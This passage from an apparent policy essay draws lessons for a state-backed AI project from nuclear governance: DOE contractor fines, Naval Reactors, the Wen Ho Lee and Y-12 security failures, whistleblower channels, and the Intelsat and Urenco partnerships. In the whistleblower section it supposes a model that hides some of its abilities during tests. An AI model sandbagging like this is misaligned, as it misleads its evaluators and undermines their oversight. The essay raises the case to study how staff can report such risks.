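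A case usually begins when the contractor reports its own violation in a department database, as it is expected to do. The department's enforcement office decides whether to investigate and may then issue a notice with a proposed fine, which the contractor can contest. The contractor must pay any fine out of its own money rather than charge it to the government.

The department can cut a fine by up to half if the contractor found and reported the problem promptly, and by up to another half if it fixed the problem well. At the original rate, a contractor that hid a thirty-day violation could owe $3 million, while one that reported and corrected it quickly might owe nothing. This gives contractors a better reason to be honest than Rockwell had under its award fee, provided they think the department might find out anyway.

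For their first seventeen years, the fines did not apply to several operators that Congress had exempted by name, including the University of California and the AT&T company that ran Sandia. An official report listed by the Los Alamos Study Group pointed out that the university, which then ran two of the three weapons laboratories, did not have to pay. Congress ended the exemption for new contracts in 2005.

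The department has also been reluctant to punish a contractor twice for the same failure. After the Los Alamos waste drum burst in 2014, it cited the laboratory's contractor for serious violations but proposed no fine, because it had already cut the company's fee. The power to fine adds little in such cases, and it does nothing about the department's own mistakes, since the department decides which cases to pursue and cannot fine itself.

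### An owner that knows as much as its contractors

Naval Reactors designs, builds, operates and disposes of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. It also decides whether they are safe. Formally, this is the same combination of jobs that failed at the Atomic Energy Commission.

The office answers to both the navy and the Energy Department. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it from the late 1940s until 1982, when an executive order gave his successors eight-year terms, which Congress later put into law. A director can thus expect to stay long enough to deal with the results of a hasty decision. Directors can still leave early, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, after about three years, to lead the navy.

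Contractors run the two main design laboratories, Bettis in Pennsylvania and Knolls in New York. Naval Reactors keeps its own representatives there and at the shipyards, and they report directly to headquarters. Many of its engineers spend their whole careers in the programme. They review the technical work itself instead of relying on contractor assurance systems.

The navy reports that its ships have travelled more than 170 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident. Two of its nuclear submarines sank, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, killing 228 people. The navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident, but the *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down after a leak damaged electrical equipment, leaving the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface. The rules that protected the reactor may have made the ship less safe, and the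 navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

Most of this record comes from the navy itself. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no authority over the programme, and the NRC reviews new naval designs but does not license them. GAO did examine safety and environmental practices at the Energy Department's naval reactor sites in 1991 and found them adequate. Offenhauer describes how the NRC took the nuclear navy as a model after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and required power companies to adopt more detailed operating rules and more disciplined record-keeping.

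Strict standards have not prevented misconduct. In 2014 a sailor reported that instructors at a training reactor in South Carolina were sharing the answers to a qualification exam. The navy expelled at least 34 people from the programme. Some of the cheating went back years, and the on-site supervisors had missed it.

An expert owner also has to keep its experts, and a government can lose them quickly. This happened in the rest of the National Nuclear Security Administration, to which Naval Reactors formally belongs. GAO found in 2026 that staff reductions had forced the agency to cut back its oversight of nuclear material security and had more than reversed its recent hiring gains (Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*).

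### Better oversight or an easier job?

Naval Reactors has the best accident record of the three, but it also has the most manageable job. It gave up on a sodium-cooled submarine reactor in the 1950s and has relied on pressurised water ever since. When engineers find a fault on one ship, they can check all the others for it. The crews are under military discipline and live a few yards from the reactor, and the navy knows that one accident could close foreign ports to its ships.

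The weapons plants that the safety board watches are much harder to supervise. Many of their buildings are old and unique, and they contain decades of waste that nobody fully recorded. A poor safety record at these plants does not prove that the board's advice is useless, and the navy's good record does not prove that an expert owner needs no outside check.

The army's experience suggests that the navy's success was due to more than an easier job. The army also had small reactors, some cooled by ordinary water. In January 1961 an operator at one of them, in Idaho, pulled a control rod too far out, and the reactor surged in power, killing all three men on duty. Its design allowed a single rod to start the reactor, which Naval Reactors' rules did not permit. This is only one accident, but it is some evidence that the navy's demanding engineers made a difference.

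The evidence for giving inspectors the power to withhold permission is stronger, because it does not depend on comparing accident rates. TVA had to satisfy the NRC before it could restart a reactor. The safety board's demands for reports are also legally binding on the energy secretary, but in 2026 the department failed to meet several of them and kept operating. The board's lack of enforcement powers hardly mattered while secretaries wanted its advice. It began to matter when they wanted to speed up production, which is also when an outside check is most useful.

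Long tenure and deep technical knowledge also seem to help, though their effects are harder to separate from those of the navy's stable technology. A state-backed AI project could give its safety director an eight-year term and place government engineers inside the laboratory. But the systems they supervised would change every few months, so the engineers could not rely on decades of experience with one design.

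## Secrecy, security and staff who report faults

Secrecy protects a technology from thieves such as A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from Urenco's programme to Pakistan. It also hides a programme's mistakes from people who might notice them and engineers who could correct them. The neighbours of Rocky Flats learned about its leaking oil drums only after a chemist from outside the plant tested the soil.

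Telling each employee as little as possible reduces the risk of theft, but it also leaves fewer people able to check the work for errors. The American weapons sites have sometimes kept out public scrutiny without keeping their own secrets or uranium very safe.

### Los Alamos in 1999

In 1995 American intelligence obtained a classified Chinese document that described seven US nuclear warheads. Investigators focused on one of them, the W-88, and on bomb designers at the national laboratories, and came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born engineer at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired Lee in March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* reported on the case. According to Democracy Now!, prosecutors charged him with 59 crimes nine months later.

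The government charged Lee over nuclear weapons files he had copied from secure computers onto tapes, but did not charge him with giving secrets to China. Still, 39 of the charges carried a possible life sentence, and the government persuaded the judge, James Parker, that Lee was too dangerous to release before trial. Lee spent 278 days in jail, much of it in solitary confinement.

By August 2000 Lee's lawyers had found new information, and Parker had read government documents that the defence had not seen. Parker decided that circumstances had changed and ordered Lee's release, which the government resisted. Shortly before it had to give Parker many more documents, the government agreed to free Lee if he pleaded guilty to one count of keeping a tape of defence information.

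In his closing remarks, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Parker apologised to Lee and said that the plea agreement "shields the Executive Branch from disclosing a lot of information" that might have explained its conduct. He also said that Lee's crime was serious, and thought a jury might have convicted him. Secrecy hid Lee's copying from the laboratory for years, then made the government's case against him hard to test.

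President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel of outsiders, to review security at the weapons laboratories. In June 1999 the board reported that the Energy Department had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever encountered (PFIAB 1999). Months into the espionage scandal, an employee could still copy weapons secrets to a tape and walk out with it. The board was much less sure what China had stolen, finding "plausible inferences" of espionage but no irrefutable proof. It accused politicians on both sides of exaggerating.

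PFIAB also thought the W-88 inquiry was too narrow. Many government offices, military bodies and contractors had held the key information since at least 1983, so the leak might not have come from a laboratory.

Auditors and review panels had described the same problems with the department's security for more than 25 years, often in public, so secrecy can't explain why the problems persisted. Officials who disliked a reform could wait for the next secretary, because the department had nine in its first 22 years.

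### The cost of suspecting everyone

After the scandal, the department expanded its use of polygraph tests. It also asked the National Research Council to study the method. In 2002 a council committee calculated what might happen if 10 spies worked among 10,000 employees, assuming the test was more accurate than the evidence supported.

| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail |
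|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To spare most innocent employees | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the first setting, the laboratory would have to investigate about 200 innocent people for every spy it caught, while with the second it would miss most of the spies. Any test for a very rare kind of person has this problem, including software that looks for suspicious behaviour among an AI company's staff.

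John Hamre, who led a commission on science and security at the laboratories, had expected to deal mainly with the security breaches and the department's harsh response to them. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he described a more complex problem that threatened the vitality of the laboratories' science. A laboratory that drives away its best researchers also loses valuable expertise to its rivals, even without espionage.

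### A new agency, and another failure

PFIAB wanted a new agency, rather than the department's ordinary management, to supervise the weapons laboratories. The agency could be fully independent or sit inside the department with its own staff and budget. Contractors would still run the laboratories, an arrangement the board thought had worked very well.

The board's model was the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and runs America's spy satellites. It managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers, and its security officials had a vote in decisions at every level. By contrast, the Energy Department's Albuquerque office, one of eleven field offices, alone had about 1,300 employees.

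Congress chose to keep the agency inside the department, creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which opened in March 2000. Clinton immediately weakened its separation from the department by telling the energy secretary to run it himself at first. A few months later, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared from Los Alamos and then turned up. The board's chairman told Nextgov (*DOE ignored year-old security report*, 2000) that the department had done little to follow the board's advice.

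On July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists broke into Y-12, the Tennessee site where the government stores much of its weapons uranium. They cut through three fences and defaced the outside of a building that held highly enriched uranium. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Guards inside the building heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers.

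The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures at several levels. One contractor ran the site and maintained the alarms and cameras, while another supplied the guards. When equipment broke, guards could check the area in person, so the site contractor could leave the equipment unrepaired. One important camera had been out of service for about six months.

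Federal and contractor officials received a daily list of faulty equipment at Y-12. But federal staff told the inspector general that, under the contractor assurance system, they could no longer intervene if the contractor had identified the fault and arranged a substitute. NNSA rated the site's security highly, based on quarterly reports that relied on the contractors' self-assessments. Senior officials had considered Y-12 one of their better sites.

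The agency then put the guards under the site's main contractor, which at least made one company responsible for both the guards and the cameras. The guards' company also fired the officer who had reached the activists first, although he had not decided how quickly to repair the cameras. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* defended him as the one person who had done his job, but the inspector general reported that he had neither secured the area nor drawn his weapon.

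Inspectors came to test the guards soon afterwards. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector found a copy of one written test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before it was to be given, and that officials had to rewrite the test.

### "The experiment has failed"

In January 2013 Congress set up a panel to examine how the government ran its nuclear weapons work. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led it. In March 2014 they told Congress in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* that the experiment with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a semi-autonomous agency had failed. They said NNSA and the rest of the Department of Energy had overlapping staffs and confused lines of authority, and that the agency had lost the trust of its military customers. They called Naval Reactors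 an exception, with "world class performance".

The panel's evidence included no comparison of how well NNSA and its predecessor protected secrets, and much of it concerned late projects, poor cost estimates and weak leadership. But the panel's account of unclear responsibility fits what the inspector general found at Y-12.

In its final report, the panel recommended undoing part of the 1999 reform by replacing NNSA with an office that answered clearly to the energy secretary and whose director would serve at least six years. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, explained that no secretary would willingly give up control of more than 40% of the department's budget, especially while having to certify to the president that the weapons were safe. Mies thought Congress had been naive to expect a new structure to work without a change in culture. The panel also wanted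 to pay contractors fixed fees instead of award fees, which it said diverted effort from the work.

Congress kept NNSA, and by 2020 relations between the agency, its laboratories and the military had improved. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) was "cautiously optimistic". It also listed the laboratories' old complaint that officials micromanaged them, and the officials' old complaint that the laboratories were slow to report bad news. Each habit probably encourages the other, since a manager who expects many new inspections after admitting a fault has a good reason to delay reporting it.

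### How an employee can report a fault

If managers won't pass on bad news, the staff who found it need another way to report it, and in the United States they have several.

| Channel | Who decides? | What can the employee get? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor whistleblower law | The agency, after its inspector general investigates; later a court | The job back and lost pay | Leaves out most intelligence work |
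| Nuclear whistleblower law | The Labor Department; later a court | The job back and lost pay | Covers only nuclear work |
| NRC review panel | A senior manager, advised by three experts | A reasoned answer to the technical question | The answer may be no |
| Inspector general | The inspector general | An investigation | Can recommend but not order |

Congress passed the contractor whistleblower law as a pilot in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016. It protects employees of government contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an inspector general, Congress or a few other official recipients. It doesn't protect reports to the press. An employee who is punished for making a report has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency can then order the contractor to give the employee the job back.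 If the agency refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The contractor then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

All of these steps deal with the punishment. The law does not require anyone to fix the danger that the employee reported.

Safety reports usually have to concern a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that such a danger may be hard to show for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might happen. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model hides some of its abilities during tests. The researcher thinks this makes a disaster more likely but cannot say what the disaster would be. The danger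 may be substantial, but the contractor's lawyers would argue that it isn't specific.

The law protects slightly more than that suggests, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the information is evidence of such a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering a broader test, which would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That test would cover the researcher, but it could also cover someone who published a model's weights, sincerely believing that openness was safer, so it would need a strict list of who may receive the information.

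The NRC's panels suit technical disagreements better because they examine the argument itself. Three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, review an employee's differing opinion. The employee can stay anonymous by having a colleague present the case, and can appeal the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that its reactors should stop operating until the owner proved they could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument and his appeal, but it had to give written reasons that other experts could check.

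Inspectors general can demand documents and interview staff, but they may not get everything. Donna Busche, a safety manager at Hanford, lost her job in 2014 after raising concerns. The Energy Department's inspector general could not determine whether this was retaliation because the contractors withheld more than 4,500 documents, which they said were legally privileged. A president can also remove an inspector general, as Trump did at the Energy Department in January 2025.

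### An engineer at Hanford

Walter Tamosaitis's case shows how slowly legal protection can work. Tamosaitis managed research for URS at Hanford, where URS and Bechtel were building a plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. He doubted that the mixers would keep solids from settling in the tanks, where plutonium could collect and flammable gas build up. Bechtel would earn a fee if it resolved the mixing problem by the end of June 2010.

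In early July, Tamosaitis gave managers a list of about fifty unresolved technical issues. Within days he was off the project, and he then spent more than a year in a basement office with little to do. The companies said his work on the project was already ending.

Tamosaitis complained to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which investigated. In June 2011 it concluded that the project's safety culture was flawed and discouraged technical dissent. The following year the department halted work on major parts of the plant, partly because of the mixing problem. URS laid him off in 2013. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that he could take his claim under the nuclear whistleblower law to a jury. URS settled the case for $4.1 million in August 2015 without admitting wrongdoing.

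The settlement was large, but it came five years after he lost his post, and he didn't return to the project. His warning had an effect much sooner because he also had an outside board to tell. An AI model may go through several generations in five years, so a national project would need to deal with a warning within days.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately and requiring more senior approval for a longer pause. The Augustine-Mies panel had complained that too many people at NNSA could stop important work. A short pause that expires unless someone senior renews it would limit that problem, since one mistaken objection would delay work by hours instead of months.

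### What AI companies need to keep secret

The weapons laboratories now work with AI companies, and Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that sharing data among companies, universities and laboratories gives attackers more places to try. It also suggests that some attackers might be more cautious, because the United States could mistake the theft of commercial AI for spying on nuclear weapons and respond severely. This protection is uncomfortable because it depends on the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding.

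Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI laboratories. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher mentioned a running joke that their company was the leading Chinese AI lab. Insiders also said that some executives had dismissed staff warnings about security.

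Many of these sources are anonymous, and people who think their employer is careless may be especially willing to talk. Some public cases support the worry, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI secrets for Chinese firms, but they do not show that every laboratory has lost its weights. As with the W-88, there is good evidence of weak security but much less evidence of exactly what anyone took.

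Harris and Harris also point out that many of the researchers are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing might pressure. A national project could exclude them, but it would lose a large part of the field's talent. PFIAB faced a similar choice in 1999. It was angry about security at the weapons laboratories but wanted them to keep working with foreign scientists under better controls.

An AI project does not have to keep everything equally secret. It has to protect its weights and its best training methods, but an outside expert can often judge a safety problem without seeing either. Some test results are themselves dangerous, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. The project could share those only with a small group of evaluators who have security clearances.

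A dispute at OpenAI illustrates why the rules need to be clear in advance. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

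Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements because it depends on what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed, much of which is confidential. The law may not settle it either. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects AI safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. A state-backed project could avoid this argument by naming its outside evaluators in the contract and stating what staff may show them without asking a manager first.

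## Sharing control with other countries

Deciding what staff may tell outsiders is harder when some of those outsiders own part of the project. The United States may still want foreign partners in an AI project, because it already depends on other countries for advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

Partners in earlier projects wanted influence, knowledge and a share of the product, and they rarely got all three. The satellite organisation Intelsat mainly offered its members votes, service and contracts. At Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, each partner government has a veto. Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, promised Iran a tenth of its output and never delivered any.

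### Intelsat's rules, step by step

Intelsat began in August 1964 with an interim agreement that listed nineteen countries as founders. Each chose a public body or a company to hold its share, and the United States chose COMSAT, the private company it had chartered two years earlier. The text is in the UK Government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Its voting rules work like an algorithm:

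1. Estimate how much each country will use the satellites, based on its international telephone traffic.
2. Turn the estimate into a quota, a percentage that fixes the country's share of the costs, the ownership and the votes.
3. When new countries join, cut everyone's quota in proportion, but never let the newcomers' original quotas add up to more than 17%.
4. On ordinary questions, try to agree unanimously. If that fails, a simple majority of votes decides.
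5. On fourteen listed matters, such as budgets, large contracts and charges to users, require at least 12.5 percentage points of votes on top of the largest member's own.
6. If the members have not agreed after 60 days on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches for the first global system, require only 8.5 points on top.

The first step favoured the United States, which made more international calls than any other country. According to Forethought, negotiators also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which included American traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

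| Member | Quota in 1964 | Quota if newcomers took their full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The 17% limit left the founders with at least 83% of the votes, so the American share could fall from 61% to no lower than 50.6%. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone and block any proposal.

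Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% and its minimum as 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent, because a country that started with 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9% and lost its majority. The agreement's list of quotas gives the American share as 61.0%, which produces almost exactly the minimum that Forethought reports. The 60.1% may be 61.0% with two digits swapped, or it may be the American share shortly after the start, since newcomers with about 1.5% of the votes would have reduced 61.0% to 60.1%.

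### Which allies could block a decision?

The other founders together held 39 points. The United States needed 12.5 of those points to pass a listed matter, so opponents needed more than 26.5 to block it. For decisions about the first global system, opponents needed more than 30.5 points to block a decision after 60 days.

| Members voting against an American proposal | Their points | Points left to support it | Blocked at first? | Blocked after 60 days? |
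|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6 | 18.4 | No | No |
| All the Europeans except Britain | 22.1 | 16.9 | No | No |
| The seven largest European members | 27.0 | 12.0 | Yes | No |
| All the Europeans | 30.5 | 8.5 | Yes | No |
| All the Europeans and Japan | 32.5 | 6.5 | Yes | Yes |

(These sums assume that every member had a voice on the committee. A country needed 1.5% for its own seat, so ten of the nineteen founders had to share one. Sweden, Denmark and Norway had exactly 1.5% between them.)

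Europe could block a listed decision only if it stayed almost completely united. The United States could win with the votes of Canada, Australia, Japan and any one of Britain, France or West Germany. After 60 days it could overrule all of Europe with just Canada, Australia and Japan, which together held exactly the 8.5 points it needed. The United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

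The allies did get some protection. Britain's 8.4 points were just short of 8.5, so the United States always needed at least two partners on a listed matter. The 60-day shortcut also excluded several questions that mattered to members' budgets, including user charges and COMSAT's earnings as manager, so these always needed 12.5 points.

As Intelsat grew, the United States' share of the vote would shrink, but it would also need a smaller fraction of the other members' votes to win. At the start it needed 12.5 of their 39 points, or about a third. Once the newcomers held the maximum share allowed, it would need 12.5 of 49.4, or about a quarter, and the newcomers alone could supply them. The original allies could not then block a decision that the United States and the newcomers supported, even if they all voted together. Setting the threshold as a percentage of the other members' votes, instead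 of a fixed number of points, would have avoided this.

Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. This could mean that the rules pushed the United States to compromise, or that its allies didn't force votes they knew they would lose.

### Why the allies accepted

European governments met three times in 1963 to decide whether and how to join the American system. They considered threatening to build a rival, but they lacked the technology. Ariane, the first satellite launcher that European countries successfully developed together, did not fly until 1979. The governments decided to negotiate as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

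The United States could have paid for the satellite network without other countries. The agreement estimated its cost at $200 million, the amount COMSAT raised in its first share sale. But other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated radio frequencies. A network imposed by Washington would also have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union.

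Access to technology was one of the main attractions of joining Intelsat. Members could use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own network and not for launchers. A French company, for example, could use the free licence to bid for the next Intelsat satellite, but not to build a competing network or a rocket.

Members also hoped for contracts. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, Intelsat was supposed to spread the work roughly in proportion to quotas. An ally with 6% of the votes could therefore hope for about 6% of the work if its companies could match American ones, which was difficult in the 1960s.

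The most valuable promise was probably that the terms would be renegotiated. Both sides expected Europe's technology to improve, which would strengthen its position by then. The members had to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and aimed to have them in force a year later. In return, the United States got the most influence over the early choices it cared about most, especially the type of satellite.

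The agreement had no expiry date, which favoured delay because the interim rules stayed in force until the members replaced them. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. An ally that accepts weak terms in exchange for a later renegotiation would be safer if those terms had an expiry date.

### COMSAT as owner and manager

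COMSAT was Intelsat's largest owner and its paid manager. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, assessed the bids and chose the contractors. It then cast 61% of the votes on its own recommendations. It had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, and the other members had to take on their share of the cost.

The agreement gave the other members some ways to check COMSAT's work. Any contract above $500,000 needed their approval, and their representatives could demand whatever information they needed to do their job. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess designs. They were better placed than the Energy Department was with USEC, because its officials depended on the company for information about the company's own costs.

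None of this removed the conflict of interest. An American company that preferred American suppliers could write a specification that favored them, and the allies would have had to prove that a different specification was just as good. An AI company that held the largest share of an international project and also trained the project's models would have the same advantage, and the gap in expertise between it and the members checking its work would be bigger.

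### The 1973 settlement and the end of Intelsat

Negotiations for a permanent agreement began in 1969. Japan and Australia, two of the countries the United States had brought in to balance Europe, proposed the compromise that eventually succeeded. The new agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management to Intelsat by 1979. It also gave each country one vote in a new assembly and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional networks.

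By then the United States had most of what it wanted. The network had reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small.

Intelsat then slowly lost its near-monopoly. Members built domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Because it could not charge different prices for the same service, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Its richest members lost interest in supporting it, and it became a private company in 2001.

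Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for AGI, and William MacAskill's proposal for a multinational AGI project draws on it. Intelsat's history is good evidence that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control, and that it will later give up its majority if it has promised to renegotiate, but it is weaker evidence about a military technology. Armed forces set up their own classified satellites, so America's allies never had a vote on those, and American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from military programmes. Civilian and military uses of an AI model would be much harder to separate, because the same weights could be used to write software for a bank or to help plan a cyberattack.

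### Urenco: three governments, three vetoes

The Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in March 1970, gives each country the right to an equal share of the joint business, either directly or through a company it chooses. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the business and makes every decision unanimously, without weighted votes (UK Government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971).

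The committee decides whether anyone may send centrifuge technology or equipment outside the three countries, and on what terms. It also approves the location of major plants and can give the company binding orders. But Urenco itself sets prices, finds customers and runs the plants, so the governments' vetoes rarely slow its daily work.

The treaty also protects each country's supply of uranium fuel. The company must try to meet all orders from customers in the three countries. If it cannot afford the extra capacity this requires, it must still build that capacity when the customer's side provides the missing money. In return, the three governments may not help anyone else to use centrifuges commercially.

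Urenco's commercial record suggests that a company can do well even when each partner has a veto. According to S&P Global Ratings (2026), Urenco had four plants in four countries in 2025 and more than twice the enrichment capacity of its French competitor Orano. But only three governments have to agree, and they are close allies. Unanimity would probably be much harder to reach among Intelsat's nineteen founders.

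The shares have caused more trouble than the committee. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE own the rest. In 2013 Britain and the German companies wanted to sell, but everyone agreed that nobody would sell until new safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons were in place. The Dutch government drafted a law to provide them, but it also needed changes to the company's rules, and every shareholder had to consent to those changes.

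E.ON and RWE refused, mainly because the plan ruled out listing Urenco on a stock exchange. The Netherlands and Britain could have accepted a listing under certain conditions, but the German government could not, because it was unsure whether German law would let it vet and remove shareholders. The Dutch economy minister explained the dispute in a written exchange with parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2017). Germany had let private companies hold its share, and those companies blocked, for commercial reasons, a plan that their government had helped to shape.

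### How Khan got the designs

In May 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked for Urenco directly, but within a week he was visiting its advanced enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). He later worked briefly at the plant as a translator, which may have given him access to confidential documents.

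The three governments had agreed that nobody from a fourth country could see such information without the Joint Committee's consent. According to Hansard (1979), the British energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament that nobody had asked the committee about Khan. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975, and nobody told the committee about that either. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after allegations appeared in the press.

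Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, later said he learned that year that Khan was stealing secrets. In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, Lubbers said American intelligence had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to follow him and learn more. His account needs some caution, since he was a politician recalling, many years later, a decision that turned out badly. If it is right, the United States, which had no seat on the committee, knew about the breach years before Britain and Germany did.

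The delay may have helped Pakistan. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell argued in the 1979 debate that if Britain had known about Khan, it would have noticed sooner that Pakistan was buying inverters, which control the electricity supply to centrifuge motors. Britain began to restrict exports of the relevant types of inverter in November 1978.

A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Dutch officials had concluded in 1979 that he had obtained parts of the 4M, a very advanced centrifuge design. The Dutch history site Kernenergie in Nederland reports that the government left this finding out of the account it gave parliament, and that the finding became public only in 2005. By then Khan had admitted selling enrichment technology to other countries (Breivik and Toft, 2007, *The A.Q. Khan network*).

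The committee could not have prevented the theft, because it could veto only decisions brought to it. The three governments had common security rules, but each enforced them in its own country. After the scandal, they decided that the rules were adequate in principle and agreed to monitor each other's compliance more closely. Partners in an AI project would need that monitoring from the start, and it would have to cover subcontractors. They would also need a deadline for reporting a suspected theft, and the deadline would have to apply even if an intelligence service wanted to wait.

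### Selling the use of a machine without its design

The United States later wanted a Urenco plant too, and in 1992 it signed a treaty with the three governments that provided a framework for a joint venture on American soil (*URENCO Vertrag von Washington*, 2012). The plant opened in New Mexico in 2010 and is now the country's only commercial enrichment plant.

The plant receives its centrifuges under a "black box" arrangement. The machines arrive sealed, the supplier's specialists install them, and the plant's operators can control and monitor them without learning how they work inside. The United States gets enriched uranium and local jobs, while the European governments keep the design and can attach conditions to its use.

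France made a similar arrangement. In 2005 it signed a treaty with the three Urenco governments. Urenco and Orano, formerly Areva, now each own half of the Enrichment Technology Company, which makes the centrifuges. This let France replace its old, energy-intensive enrichment plant without developing its own centrifuge.

In exchange for this convenience, the customer relies on the supplier for new machines and has to accept limits on what it does with them. This is why the New Mexico plant does not solve the American military's fuel problem, even though it is in the United States.

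An AI project could let allies use a model without giving them its weights, either over a network or on guarded computers in their own countries. This would resemble supplying centrifuges as sealed "black boxes", which lets a country enrich uranium without learning how the machines are built. The weights would need better protection than a centrifuge, because someone who copied them could use them as soon as they had enough chips, while someone who opened a centrifuge would still need years to build a plant.

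### A use the partners cannot easily veto

On June 29, 2026, Urenco announced that Britain had asked for its help in making reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and Britain is worried about its future supply from the United States. The treaty forbids the joint company to make such uranium for nuclear weapons, but this ban does not cover submarine fuel.

*United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), by the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, examines whether the partners could refuse. It concludes that Britain would most likely build a separate military plant, and that neither treaty explicitly lets the other governments stop it. The treaty's ban on using centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial work. The partners could still tell their representatives at the centrifuge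 maker to vote against supplying the machines, but this would be an internal company matter and might never become public.

The Dutch government has shown no sign of wanting to refuse. The foreign minister told parliament, in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026), that when the partners set up Urenco, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the company has to cooperate. The expert panel could not tell whether anyone had written this reservation down at the time.

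The three governments controlled what left their territory for more than fifty years, while one of them kept a military option for itself. Allies who joined an American AI project could easily end up in the same position as the other two. If they want a say over military uses of a shared model, they will need a written agreement before they contribute money or chips.

### Eurodif: Iran's expensive stake

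When France set up Eurodif in 1973, the plant was to be in France, under French law. Foreign partners would help pay for it and buy its enriched uranium, but they would not learn the technology. Keeping the technology secret reduced the risk that a partner would use it to build a bomb, but it also meant that partners could not easily judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in a newer method.

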